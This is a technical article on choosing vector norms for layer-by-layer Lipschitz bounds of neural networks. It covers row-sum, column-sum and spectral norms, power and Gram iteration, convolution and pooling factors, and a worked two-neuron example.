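# Choosing the vector norm in layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

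## Lipschitz constants, operator norms and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a neural network, it limits how much a small change to the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, can change the output. Researchers use it to certify that a classifier's answer is stable. Some training methods also depend on it. For example, the Wasserstein GAN, a method for generating synthetic images, needs an auxiliary network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

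Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so it is usually bounded layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can stretch a vector by at most a certain factor. The product of the layers' factors is an upper bound on the network's constant. Each factor depends on the norm used to measure vectors, and so do the final bound and the kind of disturbance it covers.

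### Three norms

A norm assigns a size to a vector. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. For the vector (3, −4) they give 7, 5 and 4. The first two belong to a family with one member for each $p \ge 1$,

$$\|x\|_p = \left(|x_1|^p + \dots + |x_d|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.

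The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors of size at most 1. In the plane, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, because the ℓ1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, which is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm. In d dimensions, the ℓ1 ball has 2d corners and the ℓ∞ ball has $2^d$. The norms can also differ more as d grows. For example, a change of 1 to every pixel of a 28×28 image has size 1 in ℓ∞, 28 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ1.

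A Lipschitz constant needs a norm for the input and one for the output, and they need not match. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, allow any pair. With ℓp for the input and ℓq for the output, the constant is

$$L_{p\to q}(f) = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_q}{\|x-y\|_p}.$$

When the input and output norms are both ℓp, we write $L_p(f)$ for short. If the output is a single number, every ℓq norm of it equals its absolute value, so only the input norm matters.

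### From one layer to a product

A feed-forward network alternates between affine maps $x \mapsto Wx + b$, each with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and activation functions. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces each negative entry of a vector with zero.

For the affine step, take two inputs and subtract. The bias cancels and leaves $W(x-y)$, so the Lipschitz constant of the layer is exactly the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector:

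$$\|W\|_{p\to q} = \sup_{v \ne 0} \frac{\|Wv\|_q}{\|v\|_p}.$$

This is the operator norm of W, written $\|W\|_p$ when the input and output use the same p-norm. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) derive it this way in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. They note that it equals the largest absolute column sum for ℓ1, the largest absolute row sum for ℓ∞, and the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, for ℓ2.

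The activation step assumes that the activation function acts entrywise, applying one scalar function σ to each coordinate, and that σ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $|\sigma(s)-\sigma(t)| \le |s-t|$ for all numbers s and t. Applying the activation to two vectors then cannot increase the absolute value of any coordinate of their difference. An ℓp norm cannot increase when no entry grows in absolute value, so the activation is 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) states this for ReLU.

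The choice of norm is harmless here because the function acts on each entry separately. A rotation of the plane by 45 degrees, which mixes entries, preserves ℓ2 lengths but stretches some vectors by √2 in ℓ∞. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest entry in each window of an image, also needs care. Gouk and colleagues count common pooling operations as at worst 1-Lipschitz in all p-norms, which is true of max-pooling when the windows do not overlap. When they do overlap, one pixel can sit in four windows and change all four outputs by the same amount. This can increase distances by a factor of 4 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2, but it does not increase them in ℓ∞.

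What remains is to chain the steps. If g follows f, then for any two inputs

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| \le L(g)\,\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L(g)\,L(f)\,\|x-y\|,$$

provided that the norm on the output of f is also the norm on the input of g. Applying this composition rule across K layers, with ℓp throughout and a factor of 1 for each activation, gives the product bound:

$$L_p(f) \le \|W_K\|_p \cdot \|W_{K-1}\|_p \cdots \|W_1\|_p.$$

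The bound doesn't depend on the biases, and it holds over the whole input space. It also covers convolutional layers, because convolution is a linear map. An activation whose steepest slope is c contributes a factor of c instead of 1, and for some activations c is well below 1. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier papers that had listed it as 1. The old value still gives a valid but looser bound.

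Many modern networks are not simple chains. A residual block adds its input back to its output, and since the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, Gouk and colleagues bound such a block by 1 plus the product over the layers inside it. The bounds for the blocks are then multiplied as before. The product of two layers' constants can exceed the constant of their composition, even when each is the best possible for its own layer, because the vector that the second layer stretches most may be one that the first layer never produces.

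### The gradient and the dual norm

For a network with a single output, we can also find the Lipschitz constant from the gradient. We start with a linear function $a \cdot x$. A step $h$ changes it by $a \cdot h$, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $a \cdot h$ when $h$ has size at most 1.

If the step has ℓ∞ norm at most 1, each coordinate can move by up to 1. The change is largest when every coordinate moves by 1 in the direction of the sign of $a_i$, and it equals the sum of the $|a_i|$, which is the ℓ1 norm of a. If the limit is on the ℓ1 norm instead, the best step moves only the coordinate where $|a_i|$ is largest, and the change is the ℓ∞ norm of a. Under ℓ2, the best step points along a, and the change is the Euclidean length of a. In general, the largest change under an ℓp limit is the dual norm of a, which is the ℓp* norm with $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual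 to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

The same holds for curved functions if one takes the worst gradient:

$$L_p(f) = \sup_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_{p^*}.$$

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) proves this for differentiable functions, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Jordan and Dimakis extend the formula to all Lipschitz functions, including those with several outputs, for which an operator norm of the matrix of derivatives replaces the dual norm.

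For ReLU networks an elementary argument is enough. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many polyhedral regions and is affine on each, with one gradient per region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Lipschitz constant is exactly the largest dual norm $\|a\|_{p^*}$ among the region gradients $a$. The constant is at least this large because a short step in the worst direction inside a region with gradient $a$ already achieves the ratio $\|a\|_{p^*}$. It is no larger because the straight line between any two inputs $x$ and $y$ passes through finitely many regions. On each piece the function changes by at most the largest dual norm times the length of that piece, and the lengths add up to $\|x-y\|_p$.

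Only gradients from the interiors of regions count. Software can return a wrong value on a boundary. Jordan and Dimakis show this by writing the identity function as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. PyTorch takes the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it computes a derivative of 2 at the origin, where the true derivative is 1.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider the network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output

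$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Its weight matrices are W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W2 = [1, 1], and it has no biases. The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ divide the plane into four wedges. In each wedge the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons, those with positive input.

| Sign of x1+x2 | Sign of x1−x2 | Gradient | ℓ∞ norm of gradient (inputs in ℓ1) | ℓ2 norm of gradient (inputs in ℓ2) | ℓ1 norm of gradient (inputs in ℓ∞) |
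|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + | − | (1, 1) | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| − | + | (1, −1) | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| + | + | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The largest entry in each of the last three columns is 2, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2 in all three norms. No smaller constant works, because the output rises from 2 to 4 between (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are distance 1 apart in each norm.

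A function's Lipschitz constant usually depends on the input norm. For example, the linear function $x_1 + x_2$ has constants 1, √2 and 2 for inputs in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and a sum of d coordinates has constants 1, √d and d. The small network has the same constant in all three norms, so any difference between its three product bounds comes from the bounding method alone.

The network also belongs to a family with a tidy general formula. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, study functions of the form $\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$ and show that

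$$L_p(f) = \max_{S} \Big\| \sum_{i \in S} w_i \Big\|_{p^*},$$

where S ranges over all subsets of the hidden neurons. With $w_1 = (1,1)$ and $w_2 = (1,-1)$ the four subsets give the four gradients in the table. In larger networks some subsets correspond to no region at all. Das and colleagues draw an example with three neurons, eight subsets and only six regions. The formula survives because the leftover sums lie in the convex hull of the true gradients, and a norm over a convex hull is largest at a corner.

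### Where the spectral product came from

The layerwise bound entered deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that made adversarial examples famous. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found that imperceptible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and they wanted a way to measure and control this instability. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer by the largest singular value of its weight matrix, observed that ReLU does not expand distances, and multiplied the layer bounds to get a bound for the whole network.

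For the image classifier AlexNet, they published a bound for each of the eight weight layers, ranging from 2.75 for the first convolution to 11 for the fifth. They did not print the product, which is about 790,000, excluding the network's normalisation layers. They noted that a small bound guarantees stability, but a large one does not prove that adversarial examples exist. They also proposed penalising the bounds during training but did not try it.

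It is harder to document why the Euclidean norm became the default, but habit seems to have played a large part. Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples by minimising the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, so ℓ2 was the natural norm for their stability analysis too. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a training method and gave both the spectral and the row-sum version of the bound. Its experiments used only the ℓ2 constraint, which they enforced by keeping the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal. A year later Gouk and colleagues described previous work as having considered only ℓ2, which was not quite accurate because *Parseval Networks* had covered the row-sum bound in its theory.

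The ℓ2 norm also has mathematical advantages. Das and colleagues point out that, unlike ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it does not change under orthogonal transformations such as rotations. An orthogonal weight matrix therefore has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which makes it useful for building networks with a small bound. By 2026 the convention was settled enough that Luo and colleagues use "Lipschitz" in their survey to mean Lipschitz in ℓ2 unless they specify otherwise.

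### Why settle for a bound

The table above needed four gradients, but a network with n hidden neurons can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and finding the one whose gradient has the largest norm is a combinatorial search. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that computing the ℓ2 constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two weight layers. They showed that a fast algorithm for it would also maximise convex quadratic functions over a hypercube, which is known to be hard. Froese and colleagues extended the result to every ℓp norm.

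Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. They also built an exact solver for these two norms using mixed-integer programming, but its running time is exponential in the worst case, and they do not expect it to handle large image classifiers.

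The norm does affect how hard the true constant is to compute in one class, the input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, as in the small network above. For these, Froese and colleagues compute the ℓ1 constant in polynomial time. With one hidden layer, only the largest single entry of a gradient matters, so one can go through the coordinates in turn and switch on just the neurons whose weights there are positive, or just those whose weights are negative. In the example, the first coordinate gives 1 + 1 = 2. The ℓ∞ constant takes time that grows as $2^d$ in the input dimension d but only polynomially in the size of the network. The constant is harder to find for ℓ2, the norm with the most popular product bound, and for every other rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. Das and colleagues proved that for these norms no comparable separation between dimension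 and network size is possible under standard assumptions, and that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best available method.

Computing a product of operator norms takes one number per weight matrix and no search over activation patterns. The product is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. Sampling gradients at many inputs gives only a lower estimate, which cannot certify anything because a steeper region may lie between the samples. Latorre and colleagues call the product "rather loose and overly pessimistic". They and others have developed tighter upper bounds using linear and semidefinite programming, but these require much more computation.

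## Computing a layer's norm: row sums, column sums and singular values

For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, summing the absolute values of entries gives a weight matrix's operator norm exactly. The ℓ2 norm requires an iterative method to find the largest singular value, and the usual method approaches that value from below. If it stops early, the computed bound can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant it is supposed to bound.

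### Row sums and column sums

Row i of a weight matrix W holds the weights coming into neuron i, and column j holds the weights going out from input j. Take any vector v whose entries all have absolute value at most 1. Then

$$|(Wv)_i| = \Big|\sum_j W_{ij} v_j\Big| \le \sum_j |W_{ij}|,$$

so no entry of Wv can exceed the largest absolute row sum. To reach that value, pick the row with the largest sum and let each $v_j$ be the sign of $W_{ij}$. Every term in that row then equals $|W_{ij}|$, which proves that

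$$\|W\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}|.$$

For ℓ1, think of Wv as a combination of the columns of W, with coefficient $v_j$ on column $W_{:j}$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|Wv\|_1 \le \sum_j |v_j| \, \|W_{:j}\|_1 \le \Big(\max_j \|W_{:j}\|_1\Big) \|v\|_1.$$

A coordinate vector, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, picks out a single column. The coordinate vector for the column with the largest sum turns both inequalities into equalities, so

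$$\|W\|_1 = \max_j \sum_i |W_{ij}|.$$

For example, the matrix [[3, −4], [1, 2]] has absolute row sums 7 and 3 and absolute column sums 4 and 6. It sends the sign vector (1, −1) to (7, −1), whose largest absolute entry is 7. It sends the coordinate vector (0, 1) to (−4, 2), whose ℓ1 norm is 6.

The shapes of the unit balls help explain why the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of W are so easy to compute. The size of Wv is a convex function of v, so over a ball with corners it is largest at a corner. Computing every column sum amounts to checking all 2d corners of the ℓ1 ball. The ℓ∞ ball has $2^d$ corners, but we can treat the rows one at a time, and the signs of a row's entries determine which corner maximizes that row's output. The ℓ2 ball has no corners, so we can't compute its norm this way.

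Row sums and column sums both take a single pass over the matrix, so the time grows linearly with the number of weights, as Gouk and colleagues note. The results are exact apart from rounding in the additions.

The spectral norm depends on the signs of the weights, while the row and column sums do not, because they use absolute values. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) illustrates this with the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], whose spectral norm is √2. Replacing the −1 with 1 raises the norm to 2. A method for ℓ2 therefore has to account for cancellation between weights.

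### Power iteration and its underestimate

The squared length of Wv is $v^\top W^\top W v$. The matrix $W^\top W$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of length 1. Their eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of W. If v has component $c_i$ along $u_i$, then

$$\frac{\|Wv\|_2^2}{\|v\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

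The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared singular values. It is largest when v points along $u_1$, where it equals $\sigma_1^2$.

A full singular value decomposition finds every $\sigma_i$, although we need only the first. Power iteration looks for $u_1$ alone:

1. Draw a random vector v.
2. Replace v with $W^\top W v$.
3. Divide v by its length, to keep the numbers from overflowing or vanishing.
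4. After k rounds of steps 2 and 3, return $\|Wv\|_2 / \|v\|_2$.

Each round multiplies $c_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component along $u_1$ gains on all those with smaller singular values. If the $c_i$ are the components of the starting vector, the square of the estimate after k rounds is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \sigma_i^{4k+2}}{\sum_i c_i^2 \sigma_i^{4k}}.$$

This is still a weighted average of the $\sigma_i^2$, so it cannot exceed $\sigma_1^2$. The algorithm computes how much W stretches one particular vector, whereas the norm is the maximum over all vectors. The estimate increases towards $\sigma_1$ as k grows, unless the starting vector is perpendicular to $u_1$. Convergence is slow when $\sigma_2$ is close to $\sigma_1$.

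*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) tested power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2000×1000. On average, the estimate of the largest singular value was 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Some runs needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully.

An error of 1% in a layer's norm may be harmless when the norm only serves as a penalty in training, but not in a certificate, partly because the errors multiply across layers. If the norm of each of 50 layers is 1% too low, the product is about 40% too low. Certified radii are inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so they would be about 65% larger than the correct product justifies. The true Lipschitz constant is usually far enough below the product bound that the radii are still valid, but the calculation no longer proves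 it.

The algorithm is also easy to implement incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a bug in the normalisation of step 3 in a certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses power iteration. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This barely changed the network's behaviour, but it made the certifier compute tiny Lipschitz constants. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to perturbations of ℓ2 size 1.58. They then found adversarial examples of that size for 8,682 of the certified images.

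### Gram iteration

A safe method has to approach the norm from above. The simplest upper bound on the spectral norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which also equals $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$. It can be far too large, by a factor of √n for an orthogonal n×n matrix. Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for neural networks, shrinks this excess by repeatedly replacing the matrix with its Gram matrix:

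$$G_0 = W, \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t^\top G_t.$$

Each step squares all the singular values. After t steps they are $\sigma_i^{2^t}$, and the $2^t$-th root of the Frobenius norm is

$$\|G_t\|_F^{1/2^t} = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q = 2^{t+1}.$$

This is the ℓq norm of the singular values. It is at least as large as the largest singular value and approaches it as q grows, just as ℓp norms approach ℓ∞. The exponent doubles at every step, so convergence is fast.

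Consider a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, so its true norm is 1, and start power iteration from a vector with equal components along the two eigenvectors.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

We can stop Gram iteration at any row of this table and still have a valid bound. After ten steps on a 1000×1000 matrix, the bound is at most 0.34% above the spectral norm, even in the worst case, where all the singular values are equal.

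A Gram step takes more computation than a round of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices very quickly. On the 2000×1000 matrices, ten Gram steps took 1.8 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by less than one part in 100,000. A thousand rounds of power iteration took 104 milliseconds, and the full decomposition took 1.5 seconds. Repeated squaring soon produces enormous numbers, so the code rescales the matrix at each step and undoes the scaling at the end.

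Tobler and colleagues built their own certifier on Gram iteration and verified the code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier computes with exact fractions, which would grow unmanageably long, so each step cuts the entries to 16 decimal places. The discarded part is a matrix E. By Weyl's inequality, removing E changes the norm by at most the norm of E, so the program adds an upper bound on the norm of E to its result. It also rounds every square root upwards. The proof assumes two standard facts as axioms: the spectral norm of $M^\top M$ is the square of that of M, and the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm.

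On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of test images at ℓ2 radius 0.3, against 95.76% for the unverified program of Leino and colleagues. The slowest step was computing the norms, which took about 20 minutes for a network trained on images of clothing and hours for one trained on small colour photographs. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. An ℓ∞ version would need no iteration, square roots or error tracking to compute its norms, because a sum of fractions is another fraction.

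### A bound from the two sums, and other values of p

The row and column sums also give a safe bound on the spectral norm:

$$\|A\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|A\|_1 \, \|A\|_\infty}.$$

To prove it, let u be an eigenvector of $A^\top A$ with eigenvalue $\sigma_1^2$. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \|u\|_\infty = \|A^\top A u\|_\infty \le \|A^\top\|_\infty \|A\|_\infty \|u\|_\infty,$$

and the row sums of $A^\top$ are the column sums of A. Dividing by $\|u\|_\infty$ and taking the square root gives the bound. For the matrix [[3, −4], [1, 2]] it is √42 ≈ 6.48, and the true spectral norm is 5.12.

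The bound is exact for some matrices, including nonnegative ones whose row sums are all equal and whose column sums are all equal. It is loose when the signs produce a lot of cancellation. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, it can be too large by a factor of up to $(mn)^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a 1000×1000 layer. The first layer of the small network, [[1, 1], [1, −1]], is a worst case for its size, with a spectral norm of √2 and a bound of 2.

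*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to other matrix norms, including the row-sum norm. One step gives $\|A\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|A^\top A\|_\infty}$, which is never larger than the geometric mean of the row-sum and column-sum norms. For [[1, 1], [1, −1]], this bound equals the spectral norm, √2, because the Gram matrix is twice the identity. The paper's theorem also includes an upper bound before the first step, but this is false for the row-sum norm, since a matrix with the single column (1, 1) has row-sum norm 1 and spectral norm √2.

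For values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞, even a single layer is a hard problem. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2010), in *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, proved that for every other rational p, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the operator norm to arbitrary precision unless P = NP. Upper bounds are still available. The Riesz–Thorin interpolation theorem gives

$$\|A\|_p \le \|A\|_1^{1/p} \, \|A\|_\infty^{1-1/p},$$

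and the geometric-mean bound is the case p = 2.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. Like any other linear layer, it has a weight matrix, but this matrix is much larger than the kernel. A 3×3 kernel with 256 input channels and 512 output channels has about 1.2 million weights. On a 32×32 image, the full matrix has 137 billion entries, most of them zero. All the methods below work from the kernel and avoid building this matrix.

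Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, derived exact formulas for ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Write $K_{i,j,k,t}$ for the weight from input channel j to output channel i at kernel position (k, t). An output pixel in channel i is a weighted sum that uses each weight of that channel once, so its row sum is the sum of their absolute values:

$$\|\mathrm{conv}\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_{j,k,t} |K_{i,j,k,t}|.$$

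Near the border, some kernel entries fall on the zeros that pad the image, so the row loses those entries. This doesn't affect the maximum row sum as long as the kernel fits entirely inside the image at some position. The stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time, only determines which rows exist, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

For ℓ1 we follow one input pixel and ask which kernel positions land on it as the kernel moves. Call such a set of positions A. Then

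$$\|\mathrm{conv}\|_1 = \max_j \max_A \sum_{(k,t)\in A} \sum_i |K_{i,j,k,t}|.$$

With stride 1, an interior pixel of a reasonably large image is multiplied by every kernel weight. With stride 2, the kernel skips every other placement in each direction, so each pixel is multiplied by only some of the weights. For a 3×3 kernel, these are the four corners, the left and right edge midpoints, the top and bottom edge midpoints, or the centre, depending on the pixel's position. If there is one channel and all nine weights are 1, the ℓ∞ norm is 9 for either stride, while the ℓ1 norm drops from 9 with stride 1 to 4 with stride 2.

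Padding matters when the image is small. On a 4×4 image without padding, a 3×3 kernel has only four placements, so each pixel is multiplied by at most four of the nine kernel entries. Adding one ring of zeros around the image is enough for each interior pixel to be multiplied by all nine.

Gouk and colleagues published a simpler ℓ1 formula that always sums over the whole kernel. Liang and Huang criticise it for ignoring stride and padding. Where these affect the norm, the formula overestimates it, but the result is still a valid upper bound.

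The ℓ2 norm of a convolution is harder to compute. A popular shortcut reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and takes the spectral norm of that matrix. Gouk and colleagues objected that this can be highly inaccurate. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, show that the shortcut can underestimate the true norm but never overestimate it, because the reshaped kernel is a submatrix of the layer's full matrix. This makes it unsafe to use in an upper bound. For the 3×3 kernel of ones, the shortcut gives 3, but the true norm is close to 9 on a large image, since the layer multiplies a constant image by 9 everywhere except at the border.

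There are several sounder approaches:

- Gouk and colleagues run power iteration through the layer itself. Multiplying by W is a convolution and multiplying by $W^\top$ is a transposed convolution, so standard software handles stride and padding automatically. The result is still an underestimate if the iteration stops early.
- If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), a Fourier transform splits the huge matrix into one small matrix per frequency. The largest singular value among these is the exact norm. Sedghi, Gupta and Long introduced this method in 2019. van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, compute the small matrices more directly, reducing the operation count for an n×n image with c channels from order $n^2c^2(c+\log n)$ to $n^2c^3$. When c is in the hundreds, log n is small next to it, so the saving in this count is slight.
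- Gram iteration can replace the decomposition of each small matrix. Delattre and colleagues did this in 2023 and obtained a fast upper bound for circular padding.
- Grishina and colleagues bound the norm by $\sqrt{hw}$ times a tensor norm of the kernel, where h and w are its height and width. The bound holds for zero or circular padding, and its cost doesn't depend on the image size. For a 3×3 kernel it is at most three times too large. However, they compute the tensor norm with a variant of power iteration that may need several restarts to find the true maximum, so the computed value is not automatically safe.

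Most real networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that circular approximations can be far off for other types of convolution. In the image classifier ResNet18 the differences are small, but the circular value can be too low to be a valid upper bound. For one of the network's 20 convolutional layers, Delattre and colleagues report a circular value of 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gives 4.41, which is itself an underestimate. Their 2024 paper fixes this by running Gram iteration directly on the zero-padded kernel, convolving it with itself at each step. The algorithm's last step takes a row-sum norm, so this certified ℓ2 bound also ends with a sum of absolute values.

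Small errors in each layer's norm can multiply into a very large error in the bound for the whole network. In their 2023 experiments, Delattre and colleagues compared whole-network bounds with a reference product computed by power iteration. For ResNet18, the bound from Gram iteration was 1.47 times the reference. An earlier bound by Singla and Feizi was 88 times the reference, although for most layers it was only 10 to 50% too high. For ResNet152, which has many more layers, the ratios were 1.9 and about 84,000.

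### How much slower is ℓ2?

In 2020, speed was a strong reason to use row and column sums. Liang and Huang timed 100 runs for the 3×3 kernel with 256 input and 512 output channels. Computing the ℓ∞ norm took 0.009 seconds in total, and the ℓ1 norm took 0.012 seconds. Power iteration, as implemented by Scaman and Virmaux, took 59 seconds, and the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues took 490 seconds.

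Three years later, Delattre and colleagues timed a kernel of the same shape in ResNet18. The table gives both sets of measurements per run. The first four rows come from Liang and Huang, and the last three from Delattre and colleagues.

| Method | Norm | Time per run | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row sums | ℓ∞ | 0.09 ms | GTX 1080 Ti |
| Column sums | ℓ1 | 0.12 ms | GTX 1080 Ti |
| Power iteration | ℓ2 | 594 ms | GTX 1080 Ti |
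| Fourier, full decomposition | ℓ2 | 4,900 ms | GTX 1080 Ti |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | ℓ2 | 450 ms | RTX A6000 |
| Fourier, full decomposition | ℓ2 | 3,550 ms | RTX A6000 |
| Fourier, Gram iteration | ℓ2 | 1.1 ms | RTX A6000 |

The fastest ℓ2 method used to take about 6,600 times as long as computing the ℓ∞ norm, and now takes about 12 times as long. The comparison is rough because the GPUs and image sizes differ and the Gram figure assumes circular padding. But most of the gain seems to come from the algorithm, since the older ℓ2 methods were still hundreds or thousands of times slower than Gram iteration on the newer GPU.

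Computing the ℓ2 norm takes about a millisecond per layer, so speed is no longer a good reason to avoid it in training. When Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet18 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, penalising the spectral norms lengthened each pass through the data from 746 to 782 seconds. Row and column sums are still simpler, and they are exact for any common padding.

Liang and Huang argued that their sums can replace the spectral norm because the norms of a matrix differ by at most a factor that depends on the matrix's size. But that factor can be large. For the kernel in the table, even the geometric mean of the two sums could be 57 times the spectral norm.

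### Max-pooling with overlapping windows

Max-pooling layers have no weights, but their factor in the product also depends on the norm. The maximum over a window changes by at most the largest change to any pixel in that window. Every output therefore changes by at most the ℓ∞ norm of the input change, so max-pooling is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ however much the windows overlap.

For ℓp with finite p, the p-th power of each output's change is at most the sum of $|\delta_i|^p$ over the pixels in its window, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel i. If no pixel belongs to more than m windows, these powers add up to at most $m\sum_i|\delta_i|^p$, and taking the p-th root gives a Lipschitz constant of at most $m^{1/p}$. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) states this result. The constant is exactly $m^{1/p}$ when some pixel lies in m windows, because raising that pixel from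 0 to 1 in an all-zero image raises all m outputs by 1.

AlexNet and ResNet18 both use 3×3 windows with stride 2, so a pixel can belong to four windows. This gives the factors of 4 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2 mentioned earlier. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), which proves the ℓ2 case, notes that the literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap. The ℓ2 rule that Delattre and colleagues quote accounts for overlap but uses a factor of m where √m is enough, which doubles the bound for a network with one such layer.

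Pintore and Després seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that ℓ1 is the best norm for max-pooling. They rewrite the maximum of two numbers as

$$\max(a,b) = \tfrac12(a+b) + \tfrac12|a-b|$$

and bound the two parts separately. For a single window this gives the correct factor of 1 in ℓ1 but a factor of 2 in ℓ∞, and the excess grows with the size of the window. The looseness comes from splitting the maximum in two. The maximum itself is 1-Lipschitz in both norms.

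Average pooling over non-overlapping 2×2 windows has its smallest norm in ℓ1. Each output is a quarter of the sum of four pixels, so the row sums are 1, the column sums are 1/4, and the spectral norm is 1/2. The layer therefore reduces the product bound by a factor of 4 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2, and leaves it unchanged in ℓ∞.

### The three products for the small network

We can now compute the bounds for f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), whose true Lipschitz constant is 2 in all three norms. The first weight matrix is [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Each row and each column has absolute sum 2, and the spectral norm is √2. The second matrix is the single row [1, 1], with row sum 2, column sums 1 and spectral norm √2.

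| Norm | First layer | Second layer | Product bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 products are exact because a single input step produces the maximum stretch in both layers. Moving from (1, 0) to (2, 0) changes the hidden vector by (1, 1), which has ℓ1 norm 2 and ℓ2 norm √2. The second layer adds the two entries, so the output changes by 2.

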